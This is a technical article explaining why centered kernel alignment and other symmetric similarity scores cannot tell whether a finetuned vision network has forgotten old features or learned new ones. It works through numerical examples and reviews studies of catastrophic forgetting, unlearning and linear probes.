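# Why symmetric similarity scores cannot tell whether a finetuned network has learned new features or forgotten old ones

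## What finetuning can do to the features of a layer

Finetuning takes a neural network that has already learned one task, usually from a very large dataset, and trains it further on a smaller dataset from another task. The first stage is called pretraining. Finetuned networks usually do better on the second task than networks trained on it from scratch, and the method is common in computer vision and language processing. Its effect on the network's internal features is less well understood. Each layer may lose some of the features it used to detect, begin to detect new ones, or do both. Researchers usually measure the change with a similarity score, a single number for how alike two layers are. The most common is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1. A low value shows that a layer changed, but not whether it lost features or gained them.

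*What Happens During Finetuning of Vision Transformers* (Merlin, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) studies a typical case. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and passes them through a stack of layers, twelve in this model. The network was first trained to classify the everyday photographs in ImageNet, then finetuned on several other datasets, including the satellite images of EuroSAT. ImageNet contains many animals, so some layer of the pretrained network probably responds to fur. Detecting fur doesn't help classify satellite images of farmland and rivers, but detecting the texture of a ploughed field might, and the pretrained network had little reason to respond to that texture.

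### From activations to response patterns

A layer consists of units, and each unit produces one number, its activation, for every input. Running $n$ images through a layer with $p$ units gives a table of activations with $n$ rows and $p$ columns, called the representation matrix. To compare a pretrained layer with the same layer after finetuning (further training), we run the same $n$ images through both networks and get one table for each. We then centre each table by subtracting each column's mean from that column, so that each unit averages zero over the images and only its variation from image to image remains. We call the centred table $X$.

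The choice of images matters because centring removes any feature that takes the same value on all of them. If every photograph comes from a satellite, none of them shows fur, so comparing the two tables cannot reveal whether the layer still responds to fur after finetuning. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) note this limitation of their own measure in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*. They study machine unlearning, the attempt to remove the influence of some training data from a trained network, but their way of describing a layer also applies to finetuning.

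A feature is a direction in the layer's activations that responds to some property of the input. A direction assigns a weight to each unit, for example 0.8 to unit 12, 0.6 to unit 40 and zero to the rest. The weighted sum of the units in each row of $X$ gives one value per image. The feature's response pattern is this list of $n$ values, scaled to length one.

To find the directions without guessing, Dolgova and colleagues use principal component analysis. It picks the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. The response patterns also come straight out of the Gram matrix,

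$$K = XX^\top,$$

a table with one row and one column per image. Each entry is the inner product of the centred activations for two images: large and positive when the layer treats them alike, negative when it places them on opposite sides of the average. The Gram matrix splits into a sum,

$$K = \sum_j \lambda_j\, u_j u_j^\top,$$

in which each $u_j$ is a response pattern and the eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ is its strength, the amount of the layer's variation that the feature accounts for. The strengths add up to the total, so a feature of strength 16 in a layer whose strengths sum to 20 carries 80% of the variation.

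This decomposition is not unique. Flipping the sign of a response pattern changes nothing, and when two features have equal strength, any rotation of the pair fits equally well. A more serious limit is that the patterns in the sum are always at right angles to one another, so a layer with $p$ units yields at most $p$ of them. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) points out that networks can encode more features than they have units by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. A principal component may then blend several properties that a person would name separately. One can still ask whether a blend survived finetuning, but it need not correspond to a single property such as "fur".

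### Why not compare the units one by one?

Comparing a single unit before and after finetuning can be misleading, because single units often respond to several things at once and training can spread the same information across units in a new way. Suppose a layer has two units and sees four photographs. Before finetuning, unit A responds to water and unit B responds, more weakly, to right angles. Finetuning then rotates the pair's responses by 45 degrees, so each unit responds to a mix of water and right angles, although the layer as a whole carries the same information.

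| Photograph | A before | B before | A after | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 2 | 1 | 0.71 | 2.12 |
| Lake | 2 | −1 | 2.12 | 0.71 |
| Housing estate | −2 | 1 | −2.12 | −0.71 |
| Forest | −2 | −1 | −0.71 | −2.12 |

The response to right angles is intact, because subtracting the new unit A from the new unit B and dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives back the old values of B. But those old values correlate with the new A at −0.45 and with the new B at 0.45, so anyone matching units would conclude that the response had mostly gone. The Gram matrix is the same before and after finetuning. The inner product of harbour and lake, for instance, is 3 in both cases, and both Gram matrices split into a water pattern of strength 16 and a right-angle pattern of strength 4.

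*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) describes two earlier attempts to match units. One paired individual units by correlation. The other searched for groups of units that could predict each other, and found only very small groups in intermediate layers. The paper proposes comparing the relations between images instead, because these stay the same when the units are rotated or reshuffled. CKA does this by measuring the normalised overlap of two Gram matrices. In the main test, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten networks of identical design from different random starting weights, then matched each layer to the most similar layer in the other networks. Linear CKA, the simplest form, found the correct counterpart 99.3% of the time, while no measure outside the CKA family did better than 45.4%. This result helps explain why CKA became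 the standard tool.

### The possible outcomes for a layer

Once both layers are in the form of response patterns and strengths, one can state what finetuning may have done:

- Features kept. The same response pattern appears in both layers at about the same strength. Responses to edges and plain colours are likely candidates in the satellite case.
- Features lost. A pattern of the pretrained layer has no counterpart in the finetuned layer.
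- Features gained. A pattern of the finetuned layer has no counterpart in the pretrained layer.
- Features replaced. The layer has lost some features and gained others.
- Features kept at a different strength. The pattern survives but accounts for more or less of the layer's variation than before.

Replacement is not rare. Dolgova and colleagues compared networks trained with and without part of the data and found that about as much had disappeared as had emerged. Features that matched could still differ considerably in strength. They also constructed a case in which deleting an arbitrarily small fraction of the data makes the retrained network learn a feature that the original network never had.

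Which features are at risk? Masip and colleagues work this out for a toy model in which gradient descent acts on the feature directions themselves. Write $\phi_i$ for the direction of feature $i$, with its length standing for how strongly the layer encodes it. During training on the second task its expected change in one step is

$$\Delta\phi_i = -\eta\Big(\sum_j \gamma_j \Sigma_{ij} - \beta_i\Big)\,w,$$

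where $\eta$ is the step size and $w$ is the readout, the direction along which the new task reads the layer. The number $\gamma_j$ is how heavily that readout relies on feature $j$, $\Sigma_{ij}$ is how strongly features $i$ and $j$ are active together, and $\beta_i$ is how well feature $i$ predicts the new labels. If no image of the new task activates feature $i$, both $\Sigma_{ij}$ and $\beta_i$ are zero and the feature stays where it was.

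In the toy model, satellite training would leave the fur feature alone, apart from slow fading due to weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks all weights a little at each step. The features at risk are those active in both tasks, especially those that count towards a label in the first task and against one in the second. Features in real layers are more vulnerable because they depend on weights shared with other features, in their own layer and in all the layers below. The toy model leaves out this sharing. Masip and colleagues conjecture that depth makes fading more likely.

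### One question or two

If we swap the original and finetuned layers in a comparison, features that were lost count as new, and new features count as lost. A symmetric score is unchanged by the swap, so it can measure how similar the layers are but cannot distinguish loss from gain. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) lists three standard tools as symmetric, namely CKA, mutual nearest neighbours and representational similarity analysis, and notes that they measure the degree of alignment but not its direction.

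The objection to symmetric scores has come up in at least three settings. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, raised it about invariances, which are changes to the input that leave a layer's activations almost unchanged. A network that responds identically to every input has all the invariances of any other network, but the other network does not have all of its. Merlin and colleagues applied the point to finetuning, where CKA cannot distinguish learning from forgetting. Dolgova and colleagues raised it about retraining, where CKA cannot distinguish the features that disappear from the features that emerge.

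Researchers still commonly use symmetric scores to measure feature reuse. *Tumor-aware augmentation with task-guided attention analysis improves rectal cancer segmentation* (2026) uses CKA to compare each layer of medical-imaging networks before and after finetuning, and treats a high score as "feature reuse". The best-performing variants had the lowest scores in the deepest layers, so the paper concludes that success in those layers depends more on adapting to the task than on preserving pretrained features. That may be right, but a layer that keeps every pretrained feature and adds strong new ones will also get a low score.

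Two scores can replace the single symmetric one. The retained share is how much of the pretrained layer one can recover from the finetuned layer, and a low value means the network has forgotten features. The inherited share is how much of the finetuned layer one can recover from the pretrained layer, and a low value means the network has learned new features. Both scores are directional, meaning that each takes one layer as its reference, so swapping the layers can change its value.

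| What happened to the layer | Retained share | Inherited share |
|---|---|---|
| Features kept | high | high |
| Features lost, none gained | low | high |
| Features gained, none lost | high | low |
| Features replaced | low | low |
| Features kept at a different strength | high, if the measure ignores strength | high, if the measure ignores strength |

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, use information theory to arrive at the same two questions. They define two representations as equivalent for a task only if neither adds useful information once the other is known. They illustrate the asymmetry with the input and output of a single layer. Applying the layer to the input always produces the output, but the input can't be recovered from the output if the layer discarded information.

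What can be recovered also depends on the prediction method, as Almudévar and Ortega show. Two representations may appear different under a linear predictor, which can only take weighted sums, but identical under a more flexible one. A feature that finetuning has re-encoded nonlinearly therefore counts as lost under the linear predictor and as kept under the flexible one. Neither share has a definite value without a choice of predictor.

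### Forgetting in the features and forgetting in the outputs

Merlin and colleagues observe that work on continual learning, in which a network learns one task after another, mostly measures forgetting by performance on the earlier tasks. A drop in that performance is output forgetting. Feature forgetting is a loss of features from the layer itself, that is, a low retained share. A network can show either kind of forgetting without the other.

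The satellite classifier normally gets a new final layer, or head, with one output for each type of land, so it cannot classify dog breeds, whatever has happened to its fur feature. Even with the old head in place, performance can collapse while the feature survives. This happens when the feature has rotated but the later layers still read along the old direction, which Masip and colleagues call readout misalignment. Realigning the readout restores performance as long as the feature does not overlap with others. If the feature has faded to nothing, later layers cannot read it even after realignment.

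In *Erased, but Not Gone*, a study of machine unlearning, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) applied several unlearning methods to an image classifier to make it forget one class, and compared the results with networks retrained without that class. One method, Amnesiac, reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to 0% and kept 97.87% on the rest, close to the 0% and 98.74% of a retrained network. But on images of the forgotten class, its last hidden layer had a CKA of only 0.087 with the retrained networks, compared with 0.800 for another retrained network. Because CKA is symmetric, we cannot tell from the 0.087 whether the layer still holds the old features or has become scrambled. Their relearning test addresses this more directly by counting how many epochs of finetuning on a few forgotten examples it takes to bring the class back. Yong and colleagues report that the mismatches they found make recovery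 faster.

A layer can also lose a feature that the head ignores, in which case the outputs do not change. Dolgova and colleagues prove that such agreement is fragile. If two networks have identical outputs on $n$ images, and the head of each takes one gradient step on one of the images, their predictions then differ. The sum of the squared differences over all $n$ choices of image, after dividing out the step size and the size of the gradients, equals the squared difference between the two layers' Gram matrices before centring. The centred Gram matrices, which hold the response patterns and strengths, give a lower bound on this sum.

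## Why CKA gives the same value in both directions

Let $X$ be the centred activations of the pretrained layer and $Y$ those of the finetuned layer on the same images. Linear CKA, the version Kornblith and colleagues use for most of their experiments, compares $X$ and $Y$ in three steps.

1. Form the Gram matrices $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$, the tables of inner products between images. They match in size even if the layers have different numbers of units.
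2. Multiply every entry of $K$ by the entry of $L$ in the same position and add up the products. The sum is large when both layers treat the same pairs of images as alike. It equals $\operatorname{tr}(KL)$, the sum of the diagonal entries of the matrix product $KL$.
3. Divide by the size of each matrix. The size here is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(KL)}{\|K\|_F\,\|L\|_F}$$

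Swapping the two layers exchanges $K$ and $L$. The numerator multiplies entries of $K$ by entries of $L$, and the denominator multiplies their norms. The order of multiplication doesn't matter in either case, so $\mathrm{CKA}(K,L) = \mathrm{CKA}(L,K)$. Kornblith and colleagues also tested nonlinear versions, which replace the inner product with a similarity that falls off with the distance between activations. These versions are also symmetric because they use the same formula.

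Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) note in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* that CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two Gram matrices, if we read each matrix as a vector, one long list of numbers. The angle between two vectors doesn't depend on their order, so CKA doesn't either.

The division in step 3 matters a great deal in practice. In Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test, linear CKA was almost perfect, but using the numerator alone identified the right counterpart only 22.2% of the time. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) squares both norms in the denominator, while *RL's Razor* (2025) has the correct form. Comparing a layer with itself should give 1, but with squared norms it gives $1/\|K\|_F^2$, which depends on the size of the activations. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* also describes CKA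 as unaffected by rescaling, which is true only without the squares, so the squares are probably a slip in the printed formula.

### What the sum leaves out

To see what CKA does with individual features, we can split both Gram matrices into response patterns and strengths. Let the pretrained layer have patterns $u_i$ with strengths $\lambda_i$, and the finetuned layer patterns $v_j$ with strengths $\mu_j$. Dolgova and colleagues write CKA in these terms:

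$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_i\,\mu_j\,(u_i^\top v_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}}$$

Here $u_i^\top v_j$ is simply the correlation between a pretrained feature and a finetuned feature.

The terms of the numerator form a table with a row for each pretrained feature and a column for each finetuned feature. Each cell holds a squared correlation multiplied by the two features' strengths. A row of zeros means that the network has forgotten that pretrained feature, since it has no counterpart after finetuning, while a column of zeros means that the finetuned feature is new. CKA adds up all the cells, so the total doesn't depend on whether the zeros fill a row or a column. Swapping the layers turns the rows into columns and leaves the total unchanged.

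A lost feature contributes to the first square root in the denominator, and a new feature to the second. But the formula multiplies the two roots, so a larger denominator could come from either kind of feature.

Kornblith and colleagues describe a more detailed comparison in the same paper. They multiply each response pattern $u_i$ of one network by the other network's Gram matrix and measure the length of the result. The length is zero when nothing in the other network correlates with the pattern. For two networks trained on CIFAR-10, an image dataset with ten classes, the Gram matrices had similar effects on the strongest patterns, but this agreement covered far fewer dimensions than the layers had. In the last hidden layer it covered about ten, matching the number of classes. Kornblith and colleagues considered this comparison somewhat less useful for visualisation than CKA because it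 does not reduce to one number. That detail is useful for finetuning, because running the comparison from each side would list the lost features and the new ones separately.

The formula also shows that CKA depends heavily on the strength of each feature. In the photograph example, the two-unit layer has a water pattern of strength 16 and a right-angle pattern of strength 4. If finetuning removes only the right-angle pattern, CKA is $16/\sqrt{16^2+4^2} = 0.97$. If it removes only the water pattern, CKA is 0.24. The layer loses one of its two features in both cases, so even a CKA close to 1 does not guarantee that the layer kept every feature.

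### Three changes with the same score

A small numerical example makes the problem concrete. The numbers are invented for illustration and do not come from a published study. The pretrained layer has four features of strength 1, with response patterns at right angles to one another. Finetuning changes the layer in one of these ways:

- (a) The network forgets two of the features and keeps the other two.
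- (b) The network keeps all four and adds four new ones of strength 1.
- (c) The network keeps three and replaces the fourth with a new feature of strength 1.22.

The new patterns are at right angles to the old ones and to each other. Case (b) needs at least eight units and nine images, because a smaller layer or image set cannot contain eight such patterns after centring. Only the surviving features contribute to $\operatorname{tr}(KL)$, and each contributes 1. The norm of each Gram matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared strengths.

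| Change | $\operatorname{tr}(KL)$ | $\lVert K\rVert_F$ | $\lVert L\rVert_F$ | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Two features forgotten | 2 | 2 | $\sqrt{2}$ | 0.707 |
| (b) Four features added | 4 | 2 | $\sqrt{8}$ | 0.707 |
| (c) One feature replaced | 3 | 2 | $\sqrt{4.5}$ | 0.707 |

The strength of 1.22 in case (c) makes the scores match exactly, but there is nothing special about the value 0.707. Suppose the network keeps $k$ of the four features at their old strength, and the squared strengths of its new features add up to $g$. Then

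$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{k}{2\sqrt{k+g}},$$

and a network can make up for a larger $k$ with a larger $g$. For a score of 0.707, $g$ has to be 0 if two features survive, 1.5 if three survive and 4 if all four do.

A network can also get the same score without forgetting or learning any features. If all four features remain but one grows from strength 1 to about 6.46, CKA is again 0.707.

Even a researcher who has the pretrained layer and knows it came first cannot tell from a CKA of 0.707 which change took place, because that layer is identical in all of these cases.

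### Symmetry and compression

One of CKA's two weaknesses here is that it is symmetric. A network that forgets two of its four features gets the same score as a network that starts with the remaining two and learns the two that the first forgot.

The other weakness is that CKA compresses two quantities, how much the network kept and how much of the finetuned layer is new, into one number. This weakness is not specific to CKA. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for comparing similarity measures, defines such a measure as a function that takes two representation matrices and returns a single number. A directional score for the retained share alone would separate case (a) from case (b), but it could not separate case (b) from an unchanged layer, because neither of those has lost anything.

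Squaring CKA shows how the two quantities get mixed. Since $\|K\|_F^2 = \operatorname{tr}(KK)$, and likewise for $L$,

$$\mathrm{CKA}^2 = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(KL)}{\operatorname{tr}(KK)} \times \frac{\operatorname{tr}(KL)}{\operatorname{tr}(LL)}.$$

The two factors come from simple algebra on the CKA formula and are not a published measure. The first compares the overlap with the size of the pretrained layer, and the second compares it with the size of the finetuned layer.

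| Change | $\operatorname{tr}(KL)/\operatorname{tr}(KK)$ | $\operatorname{tr}(KL)/\operatorname{tr}(LL)$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Two features forgotten | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| (b) Four features added | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (c) One feature replaced | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

In this example, the two factors behave like a retained share and an inherited share. In case (a), the network kept half of the pretrained layer, and everything in its finetuned layer is old. In case (b), it kept all of the pretrained layer, and half of its finetuned layer is old. CKA's normalisation multiplies the two factors and takes the square root, so both cases get the same score and the direction of the change is lost.

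Adding a second symmetric score may not solve the problem. If we reported the sum of the factors alongside CKA, it would be 1.5 in cases (a) and (b) and 1.42 in case (c), so we could recognise the replacement. We still could not distinguish forgetting from learning, because any symmetric combination of 0.5 and 1 is the same in either order.

### Why the two factors cannot replace CKA

Reporting the two factors separately does not reliably distinguish forgetting from learning, because rescaling a layer changes them. Suppose the network in case (a) also multiplies all its activations by $\sqrt{2}$, which doubles every strength in the finetuned layer. This neither adds nor removes features, but $\operatorname{tr}(KL)$ rises from 2 to 4 and $\operatorname{tr}(LL)$ from 2 to 8. The factors become 1 and 0.5, the same as in case (b), while CKA stays at 0.707. Judged by its factors, a network that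 forgot half its features now looks like one that forgot nothing and learned four new ones.

An ordinary correlation works the same way. The squared correlation between height and weight is the product of two regression slopes, one for predicting weight from height and one for predicting height from weight. Switching from kilograms to pounds changes both slopes but not the correlation. Kornblith and colleagues require a similarity score to ignore this kind of overall rescaling, and CKA's denominator ensures that CKA does.

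We could bring the two layers to a common scale before computing the factors, but the result depends on which scale we choose. The table gives the first and second factors for each case under three choices of scale.

| Change | Original scale | Equal total strength | Equal Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Two features forgotten | 0.50 and 1.00 | 1.00 and 0.50 | 0.71 and 0.71 |
| (b) Four features added | 1.00 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 1.00 | 0.71 and 0.71 |
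| (c) One feature replaced | 0.75 and 0.67 | 0.71 and 0.70 | 0.71 and 0.71 |

Giving both layers the same total strength reverses the conclusion in the first two cases. Dividing the first factor by the second leaves $\operatorname{tr}(LL)/\operatorname{tr}(KK)$, which contains no term that compares the layers. The factors therefore differ only when one Gram matrix has a larger Frobenius norm than the other, and if the norms are equal, both factors equal CKA. In the example, the larger matrix belongs to the layer with more features, but a real layer's Gram matrix can grow or shrink for other reasons.

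A usable directional score must therefore reflect which response patterns in one layer can be reproduced from the other, regardless of overall scale. Linear regression from one layer to the other gives such a score.

### Other symmetric scores

Most of the common alternatives to CKA are symmetric too, and some of them hide the difference between learning and forgetting even more thoroughly.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of units in each layer so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds a second pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Mean CCA is the average of these correlations, which Kornblith and colleagues compute by dividing their sum by the number of units in the narrower layer. CCA treats both layers the same way, so their order does not matter. The strength of a feature does not matter either, because the weights can scale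 up a weak feature by any amount. If we count only the directions that each layer uses, mean CCA is 1 in case (a), 1 in case (b) and 0.75 in case (c), so a layer that has lost half its features and a layer that has doubled them both get the same score as an unchanged layer.

The Procrustes distance rotates one layer's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible and measures the gap that remains. Harvey and colleagues give a form that also works for layers of different widths:

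$$d^2 = \operatorname{tr}(K) + \operatorname{tr}(L) - 2\,\|X^\top Y\|_*,$$

where $\operatorname{tr}(K)$ and $\operatorname{tr}(L)$ are the total strengths of the layers and the last term is the sum of the singular values of $X^\top Y$, which measures how much the layers share. In the four-feature example $d^2$ is 2, 4 and 2.22. Each value is the total strength of the lost features plus the total strength of the new ones. The distance thus adds up forgetting and learning, so a value of 2 could equally mean two features lost, two gained, or one of each.

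Representational similarity analysis builds a table of dissimilarities between every pair of images for each network, then correlates the two tables, usually by rank. Mutual nearest neighbours counts how many of an image's closest neighbours the two networks have in common. *RL's Razor* also describes CKNNA, which combines this idea with CKA by keeping only the Gram matrix entries for pairs of images that are neighbours in both layers. All three are symmetric because neither a correlation nor an overlap depends on which network comes first.

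Projection-weighted CCA is an exception that is easy to miss. *ReSi* lists it in the CCA family beside SVCCA, a symmetric variant that drops weak principal components before running CCA. Projection-weighted CCA keeps all the canonical correlations $\rho_i$ but takes a weighted average of them:

$$\rho_{\mathrm{PW}} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\,\rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j \big|\langle h_i, x_j\rangle\big|.$$

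Here $h_i$ is the $i$-th weighted sum found in $X$, scaled to length one, and $x_j$ is the activation of unit $j$ in $X$. The weights measure how much each $h_i$ matters to the first layer and don't depend on $Y$. Swapping the layers changes the weights and usually the score. In case (c), with one unit per feature, the score is 0.75 with weights from the pretrained layer and 0.73 with weights from the finetuned layer.

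Kornblith and colleagues classify both projection-weighted CCA and linear regression as asymmetric. They also show that squaring the correlations and the inner products in the formula above turns projection-weighted CCA into linear regression. For their layer-matching test, they added the scores from both directions, which made sense for finding matching layers but removed the directional information.

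CCA, CKA and linear regression can all be computed from the same table of squared correlations between one layer's response patterns and the other's. They differ in how they weight the cells by the strength of each pattern, meaning how much of its layer's variance it explains. CCA ignores the strengths in both layers, CKA uses the strengths in both, and linear regression uses the strengths in only one. CCA and CKA are symmetric because they treat the two layers alike, so swapping the layers doesn't change the score.

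On real networks, the choice of reference can noticeably change a directional score. Nanda and colleagues compared an ordinary image classifier with one trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input. CKA gave the pair a single value of 0.536. Their directional score, which measures shared invariances rather than shared features, was 0.405 with one network as the reference and 0.509 with the other.

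Benchmarks have given researchers little reason to look for such differences. *ReSi* compares 24 measures on six tests. One checks whether similarity tracks the absolute difference in accuracy between two networks, and another checks whether a measure can separate groups of networks that rely on different features. The other four also concern how different two networks or layers are. Klabunde and colleagues did not design the benchmark to test direction, and a measure could score perfectly on all six tests without being able to distinguish a lost feature from a new one.

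### Why researchers wanted a symmetric score

Symmetry has real advantages when there are many networks to compare. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, wanted to survey collections of thousands. They argue that this calls for a distance in the strict mathematical sense, which has to meet three conditions:

- The distance is zero exactly when two layers are equivalent, for example when one is a rotation of the other.
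- The distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A.
- The distance from A to B is never longer than the route through a third layer C (the triangle inequality).

Standard methods for clustering networks or finding a network's nearest neighbours rely on the conditions that define a metric, including symmetry and the triangle inequality. Linear regression scores are not symmetric. The usual measures based on CKA, CCA and representational similarity analysis are symmetric but can violate the triangle inequality.

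The four-feature layer gives an example of such a failure. Suppose we finetune the same pretrained network twice, and one copy keeps only the first two features while the other keeps only the last two. If we use $1 - \mathrm{CKA}$ as the distance, each copy is 0.29 from the pretrained layer. The copies share no features, so the distance between them is 1, much more than the 0.59 we get by adding their distances from the pretrained layer. Using the angle itself as the distance solves this, because each copy is then 45 degrees from the pretrained layer and 90 degrees from the other copy. Williams and colleagues repair mean CCA similarly, by taking the arccosine of the average correlation.

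They also checked how often the triangle inequality fails in practice. Using a regularised form of mean CCA on recordings from 48 regions of the mouse brain, they found that it failed for 17 of the 1,128 pairs of regions. For the first layer of networks from NAS-Bench-101, a large public collection of image classifiers, it failed for about 10% of 100,000 sampled pairs. Clustering the brain regions with the old score and with the corrected distance produced family trees that were only about 85% similar.

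Using a proper distance, Williams and colleagues could place each network as a point in an ordinary space of about 20 dimensions while keeping the distances close to their original values. With enough dimensions, 95% of the distances were off by at most about 5% for the brain data and 10% for the classifiers. Anatomically related brain regions were close together, and a classifier's position predicted its test accuracy moderately well even when the comparison used only an early layer. Such a map seems to require that the distance from A to B equal the distance from B to A.

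However, symmetry limits what the comparison can show. Williams and colleagues allow only alignments, such as rotations, that preserve distances and that another permitted alignment can undo, so fitting A to B gives the same result as fitting B to A. Forgetting cannot be undone in this way. A linear map can turn the four-feature layer into the layer of case (a) by discarding two features, but no linear map can recover those features from what is left. Linear regression can give different results in the two directions because it allows maps that discard information.

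The main argument for symmetry is weak when comparing a network before and after finetuning, because the comparison involves two layers in a known order and nobody needs to cluster them or place them on a map.

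## What studies of forgetting concluded from CKA and from linear probes

Several studies of forgetting compare a layer before and after training on a new task and treat low CKA as a sign that the layer has forgotten old features. But as the four-feature example showed, learning new features can lower CKA just as much, so how far we can trust these conclusions depends on what else the studies measured.

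### Forgetting in the later layers

When a network trains on a second task, its accuracy on the first often collapses, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu investigated which layers cause the collapse. In their main test, a network first learns five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat and deer) and then the other five. The two tasks share every layer except the head. A second test uses the same labels for both tasks but different kinds of images, so "aquatic mammals" might mean dolphins in the first task and whales in the second. They ran both tests on three standard image classifier architectures, VGG, ResNet and DenseNet.

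CKA between each layer's representations before and after training on the second task stayed high near the input and fell sharply near the output. Ramasesh and colleagues concluded that the later layers are the main source of forgetting. CKA alone shows only that the later layers changed most. Those layers could have kept all their old features and added strong new ones for frogs and ships.

Two other experiments in the paper don't use CKA. In one, freezing the lowest layers during the second task barely affected accuracy on that task, so those layers didn't have to change much. In the other, Ramasesh and colleagues trained a network on both tasks, then reset some layers to the weights they had after the first task. Resetting the highest layers raised accuracy on the first task significantly, while resetting the lowest layers helped much less.

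The resets show that changes in the later layers cause the drop in accuracy, but not that those layers lost their features. Restoring the layers would also help if the features had only moved away from the directions that the old head uses. In an appendix, Ramasesh and colleagues trained a linear classifier for the first task on activations from throughout the network after it had been trained on the second task. For ResNet, accuracy on the first task had fallen from 77.1% to 59.2%, and the new classifier brought it back to 75.9%. The same kind of classifier reached only 42.0% on an untrained network. Most of the information was therefore still somewhere in the network, though this test cannot show what any single layer had lost.

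The paper also examines two remedies for forgetting. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to weights that matter for the old task, and replay mixes stored old examples into the new training data. Both raised CKA in the later layers, and the paper concludes that they work by stabilising those layers. The later layers did change less, but CKA cannot show whether the remedies protected old features, limited the learning of new ones, or did both.

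### Reading the old task from a frozen layer

A linear probe tests directly whether a layer still carries the information that the old task needs. One freezes the network, trains a fresh linear classifier on the layer's activations using the old task's labels, and measures its accuracy on test images. Doing this before and after finetuning gives

$$\Delta_{\text{old}} = A_{\text{old}}(\text{finetuned}) - A_{\text{old}}(\text{pretrained}),$$

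where $A_{\text{old}}$ is the probe's accuracy on the old task. Because the classifier is new each time, it can follow features that have rotated or moved to other units. The difference also has a direction: if we swap the two layers, a loss of five points becomes a gain of five.

*Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari, Asadi et al., 2022) repeated the two-task CIFAR-10 test with the same models and training procedure, and reported its probe results alongside the CKA values from the earlier paper. The table gives the ResNet results, from the block nearest the input to the block nearest the output.

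| Block | CKA | Probe before | Probe after | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 63.54% | 64.62% | +1.08 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 68.24% | 69.50% | +1.26 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 71.62% | 71.34% | −0.28 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 77.64% | 76.52% | −1.12 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 80.06% | 78.98% | −1.08 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 85.82% | 80.10% | −5.72 |

In ResNet, CKA drops from 0.78 in block 3 to 0.31 in block 4, but both blocks lose about one point of probe accuracy, so most of the change in block 4 evidently did not involve information about the first task. The last block loses the most probe accuracy, which agrees with the claim about later layers, but the loss is much smaller than one would expect from its CKA of 0.22. The network's accuracy with its old head had fallen from about 85% to 64%, a drop roughly four times as large as the last block's loss in probe accuracy. In VGG, a block with a CKA of 0.66 lost 6.06 points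 of probe accuracy, more than ResNet's last block.

Davari, Asadi and colleagues also point out that CKA cannot distinguish an improvement on the old task from a deterioration. The first ResNet block has a CKA of 0.97 and gains 1.08 points of accuracy, while the first VGG block has a CKA of 0.95 and loses 1.08. These differences could be noise, since each accuracy has a sampling error of about 0.7 points on 5,000 test images. Improvement on the old task is possible, though. When Ramasesh and colleagues froze the lower layers after the second task and retrained the rest on the first, some networks did better on the first task than they had before the second.

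Using probes can also change conclusions about what protects a network from forgetting. Davari, Asadi and colleagues trained networks on ten CIFAR-100 tasks in sequence and then returned to the first task.

| Network | Accuracy after task 1 | Accuracy on task 1 after task 10 | Probe accuracy on task 1 after task 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.2% | 20.8% | 64.8% |
| ResNet-18, four times as wide | 83.3% | 21.2% | 70.5% |

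The wider network forgets as much as the narrow one when forgetting is measured from the outputs, which agrees with Ramasesh and colleagues' earlier finding that width made little difference. But the wider network does almost six points better when measured with the linear probe.

### High CKA and low plasticity

In class-incremental learning, a network receives new classes in stages and must recognise every class seen so far. Kim and Han (2023), in *On the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma of Class-Incremental Learning*, asked whether methods that prevent forgetting also prevent learning. Their networks learned 500 ImageNet classes and then five more groups of 100, with 20 images kept from each earlier class. Kim and Han used CKA to compare the networks after the first and last stages, using only images from the first 500 classes, and took a high value as a strong indicator of low forgetting.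 Most of the methods designed to limit forgetting kept CKA high across most layers.

Inferring from a high CKA that little was forgotten is safer than inferring from a low CKA that much was. If CKA on images of the old classes is close to 1, the layer can have neither lost nor gained a strong feature on those images, although it may have lost weak ones. A high CKA on those images cannot show that the network learned little, because a feature that separates two of the new classes may take nearly the same value on every image of the old ones, and CKA would then miss it.

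The claim of low plasticity is based on a different experiment, in which Kim and Han froze each network's features after the first and last stages, trained a new classifier on all 1,000 classes, and compared the accuracies.

| Training method | First stage | Last stage | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain finetuning | 60.4% | 52.2% | −8.2 |
| AFC, which restricts changes to important channels | 62.9% | 62.9% | 0.0 |
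| DER, which freezes old features and adds a new feature extractor at each stage | 60.0% | 66.9% | +6.9 |
| Training on all classes together | 60.4% | 70.8% | +10.4 |

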